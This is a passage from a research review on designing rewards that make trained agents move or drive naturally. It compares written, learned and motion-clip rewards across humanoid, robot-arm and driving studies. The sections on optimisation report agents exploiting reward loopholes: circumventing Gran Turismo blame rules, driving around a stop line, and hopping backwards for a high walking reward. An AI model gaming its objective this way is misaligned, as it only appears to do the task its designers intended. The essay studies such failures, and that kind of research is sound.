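Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that this works for any policy π that gives every action some probability. For any choice of a function v, the policy is optimal under the fixed reward

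f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

where E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the possible next states. The last two terms are potential-based shaping with Φ = −v. Apart from those terms, the reward is simply λ times the logarithm of how often the policy takes the action. A fixed reward can therefore produce varied behaviour, as long as the training method includes an entropy bonus.

This is a stronger defense of fixed rewards than of written ones. To use the formula, a designer has to know how often people take each action in every state, which in practice means fitting a model to human data. The human anchors used in driving and Diplomacy are models of this kind. A designer could instead guess the rewards by hand, but the same λ would apply to every decision. With λ at 0.118, an agent choosing between two actions would take the one worth 0.5 less about 1.4 percent of the time. That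 is harmless when choosing which side of a pillar to pass on, but not when deciding whether to brake.

An ordinary reward can also be written to produce variety. At the start of each trial, the program can assign the agent a preferred side, the left in 70 percent of trials, and reward it for complying. Each policy is then deterministic given its assigned side, but the population varies. GIGAFLOW did something similar by drawing reward weights at random for each driver.

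The cases give little evidence that a lack of variety makes movement look unnatural. The raters in the humanoid studies saw one clip of each agent at a time, and they objected to rolling and flailing, not to repetition. Policies trained with adversarial motion priors often use only a few of the recorded movements and still look lifelike. The proportions of different behaviours matter more when human-likeness is measured as a statistic. The Waymo realism score depends on the spread of simulated behaviour, so a good score requires more than one plausible way to drive. Proportions may also matter in a crowd, where a hundred characters who all pass the pillar on the same side would look strange even if each walked well.

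### Recognising good style without being able to define it

A passenger may know within a minute that a driver is too pushy, but be unable to say what distances and speeds would be acceptable. In the navigation study, some judges could only describe a feeling. If most knowledge of style is like this, a designer who writes reward terms uses only the part that is easy to state. Comparisons and demonstrations use the rest. About 900 human judgements produced a more elegant backflip than a reward formula that took two hours to write, and both Eureka and REvolve produced better-liked behaviour when people judged the results.

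Animators have faced the same difficulty for much longer. Peng and colleagues say that finding a numerical measure of naturalness is a fundamental challenge for methods that animate characters by optimisation. They add that more biologically accurate muscle simulations can improve the movement but may still leave it unnatural.

One reason for doubt is that people often disagree about good style, though they should agree if they can recognise it. The two raters in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* agreed less about naturalness than about whether the agent had completed its task. A reward learned from such judgements might reflect little more than one person's taste.

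But the raters' confidence in their scores depended heavily on the task. On the humanoid tasks, they were highly confident in all their naturalness ratings, nearly all of which were the lowest possible score. They were highly confident in 60 percent of their naturalness ratings for the tabletop arm and 47 percent for the assistive arm. People seem to be sure when a two-legged body moves badly, but less sure whether a robot arm has reached for a drawer naturally. Since written rewards have failed most clearly on humanoids, disagreement between raters doesn't explain those failures. Such disagreement is a better reason to distrust learned rewards for finer points of style, or for machines that nobody has firm expectations about.

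A different objection is that people describe faults quite well once they have something to look at. Milani and colleagues watched two agents, named three faults and wrote a penalty for each. Test drivers told the Gran Turismo team exactly what was wrong with its agents. For comparison, Escontrela and colleagues borrowed a walking reward with 13 style terms from Rudin and colleagues. They say most of those terms are there to penalise behaviour that emerges when a reward is under-specified, so the list partly records past failures.

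People therefore can't write the list of faults in advance. Whether that matters depends on how many rounds of correction it takes before new faults stop appearing. Three penalties, combined with finer steering, were enough for a character walking across a map. With Eureka's running humanoid, correcting a squat led to a waddle and then to a hop. Each round also requires a full training run. A collection of motion clips avoids most of these rounds because it rules out squatting, waddling and hopping without anyone having to think of them first.

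### Judgements that depend on facts the reward can't use

A reward function can use only what the simulator or the sensors report. If two situations produce the same measurements but people judge them differently, every formula scores them the same. The clearest example is the contact flag in *Gran Turismo*, which is the same for the driver who rams and the driver who gets rammed. Suppose an agent is at fault in 40 percent of its collisions. If the flag is the only information available, any penalty that discourages the agent from ramming others will also apply to the 60 percent of collisions where it was not at fault.

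Driving norms have a similar problem on a larger scale. Knox and colleagues list the people with an interest in how an automated car drives, including passengers, cyclists, pedestrians, nearby residents and regulators. How much weight each deserves depends on the situation, and driving culture varies by region, so a reward that doesn't depend on the region can be right in one place and wrong in another. Knox and colleagues suggest including this context in the agent's observations so that one reward function could cover many places, but someone would still have to work out what each place requires.

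In many cases, though, designers had the information they needed but could not write a rule that worked. Stewards decide who caused a collision by looking at how the cars moved, which a racing simulator records in full. The Sophy team could use which car struck the other and whether it happened on a straight or in a bend. It wrote several rules for assigning blame, but the agents found ways around them. Likewise, the Tartu simulator contained every car's path, but the researchers could not find a general rule for giving way. When facts are missing, they tend to be about people, such as whether two pedestrians are having a conversation or whether a hospital robot's errand is urgent.

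The measurements can also omit the past, as they did for the double backflip. Adding the history to them fixes this and is straightforward once somebody has noticed the problem.

Learned rewards, too, can miss what they don't measure. A character trained with a discriminator that received no velocities lay still instead of rolling. People who judge from video can miss things a simulator measures easily, such as the force of a robot's arm on a patient. Missing measurements therefore limit every method, though a designer can at least check which measurements a written reward uses.

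### Training searches for whatever the terms leave open

Most tests of a reward use ordinary behaviour, but training also produces unusual behaviour. Suppose one movement in 10,000 earns a large reward that it doesn't deserve. A designer who checks the reward against 100 recorded movements has about a 1 percent chance of finding it. An agent that tries 100,000 different movements is almost certain to find it, and training then makes that movement more common.

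This is why a reward can look right when checked against recordings and still train an agent to behave badly. In the study of rewards that a language model wrote for *Gran Turismo*, one reward agreed almost perfectly with a good one on recorded driving, but the agent trained on it collided more often than before. The Tartu agents drove around the end of a stop line, which recordings of careful drivers would not show. Knox and colleagues warn of a less visible failure, in which a shaping term can speed up learning and the designer keeps it without noticing that it has lowered the best performance the agent can reach.

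If two gaits earn the same reward, the agent has no reason to prefer the odd one, and a designer who trains several times may get a good one by luck. But when the odd behaviour exploits a loophole in the reward, more training and better algorithms make it more likely. This is roughly why *Bird's-Eye View* predicts that the gap between score and naturalness will widen.

However, optimisation can also fill the gaps in a reward with good behaviour. Digit swung its arms without a term for arm swing, and the planar walker learned to jump hurdles when it was rewarded for moving forward. The MIT Humanoid landed on its heels and pushed off from its toes, as people do, although no term described its footfalls. Jeon and colleagues suspect that the soft control of its joints may have forced it into that pattern, but they did not test this. When a reward leaves part of a movement unspecified, whether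 the result is natural depends on which movements earn more reward with that body on that ground.

Weak optimisation can produce behaviour that looks just as bad. Many humanoid policies in the *Bird's-Eye View* study could barely stay upright, and better training might have improved them. An odd gait alone therefore doesn't show that the search exploited the reward. Showing that requires a case in which the score rose as the behaviour got worse, or an identifiable loophole. The blame rules in *Gran Turismo* and the scripted humanoid that earned a high walking reward while hopping backwards both qualify.

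Fixed learned rewards also have loopholes, as Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent showed. Adversarial motion priors are better protected because if the agent finds a strange movement that scores well, the discriminator soon learns that the clips don't contain it. The Gran Turismo team's test drivers did a similar job, but only when the team arranged a test.

### Written rewards that worked and written rewards that failed

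The table sets some of the clearest successes beside some of the clearest failures, with the successes first.

| Written reward | Result | What guided the style |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use on the A1 robot (Fu and colleagues) | Walked and trotted at speeds where a sheep would, but bounced oddly when fast | Mechanical power, on uneven ground |
| Effort and pain in simulated muscles (Schumacher and colleagues) | 43 to 73 percent of the stride within the human range | Effort, with weights checked against human data |
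| Added penalties for a game character (Milani and colleagues) | Judges did no better than chance at picking out the person | Three faults seen in earlier agents |
| Gran Turismo Sophy | Conduct good enough for competition | Collision penalties, revised after test drives |
| Running humanoid with human comments (Eureka) | Most students preferred it to the automatic version | A person's comments between rounds |
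| Forward speed for a humanoid (TD-MPC2) | Students chose Puppeteer in 97.6 percent of answers | A rule that ended trials after a fall |
| Rewards for 45 humanoid tasks (TD3) | Raters found it the more human-like in 4 percent of cases | Mostly a penalty on strong control signals |
| Walking and crawling in HumanoidBench | Raters judged all nine high-scoring policies unnatural | For walking, posture, height and weak control signals |
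| Self-play driving in Tartu | Cars on the main road often gave way to cars on the side road | No term for giving way |

A penalty on effort is not enough, because two of the failures had one. But a penalty on control signals only roughly approximates one on energy, and in Heess and colleagues' reward, for example, it was small compared with the reward for speed. The successful energy reward penalized mechanical power, and the muscle models penalized effort in a body much more like a person's. The A1 also had uneven ground to discourage odd gaits, and the muscle models had a pain term. Efficiency can therefore substitute for naturalness when the measure of effort is realistic, the natural movement is also the efficient one, and something else rules out odd movements that take little effort.

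A narrow task leaves fewer ways to go wrong. In the *Bird's-Eye View* study, naturalness ratings correlated with the benchmark score at 0.71 on the tabletop tasks, where an arm might only have to close a drawer, and at 0.29 on the assistive tasks, where the arm has to work on a person's body. No experiment has gradually widened a single task, so the importance of narrowness is inferred from tasks that also differ in other ways.

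Knowing the faults beforehand helped Milani and colleagues, though finer steering may account for part of their success. It also helped the team working on the muscle models, whose pain term stopped the models from resting on a locked knee. Both teams could measure the faults they knew about. The Tartu researchers knew that their cars did not give way properly, but this didn't help because they had no formula for giving way.

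Repeated human review has the best experimental support, because two studies changed the source of the feedback while keeping much of the method the same. In the *Gran Turismo* study, searches produced a valid agent far more often when a person wrote the comments than when a language model did. In the REvolve study, replacing an automatic score with human judgements improved both methods on all three tasks. Review can also make up for the lack of the other advantages. Close racing isn't a narrow task, and the economical choice isn't the fair one, but the Sophy team learned about most of its agents' faults from the people who raced against them.

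The line between success and failure is less sharp than it looks in the table, because the studies used different standards. Outside raters compared agents trained with the failed humanoid rewards to agents that had learned from human movement, and nobody had tuned those rewards for appearance. Nobody ran such a comparison for the A1's energy-saving trot or the walk that Seo and colleagues' G1 learned in 15 minutes. Either might lose badly to a robot trained on motion clips. A few rounds of human comments might also have fixed some of the failed rewards.

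Dancing has none of the first three advantages. It uses more energy than necessary, involves the whole body, and can go wrong in more ways than anyone could list beforehand. Only repeated review remains, and that would have meant correcting one wrong step after another. To make their G1 dance, Seo and colleagues instead gave it a recording to follow.
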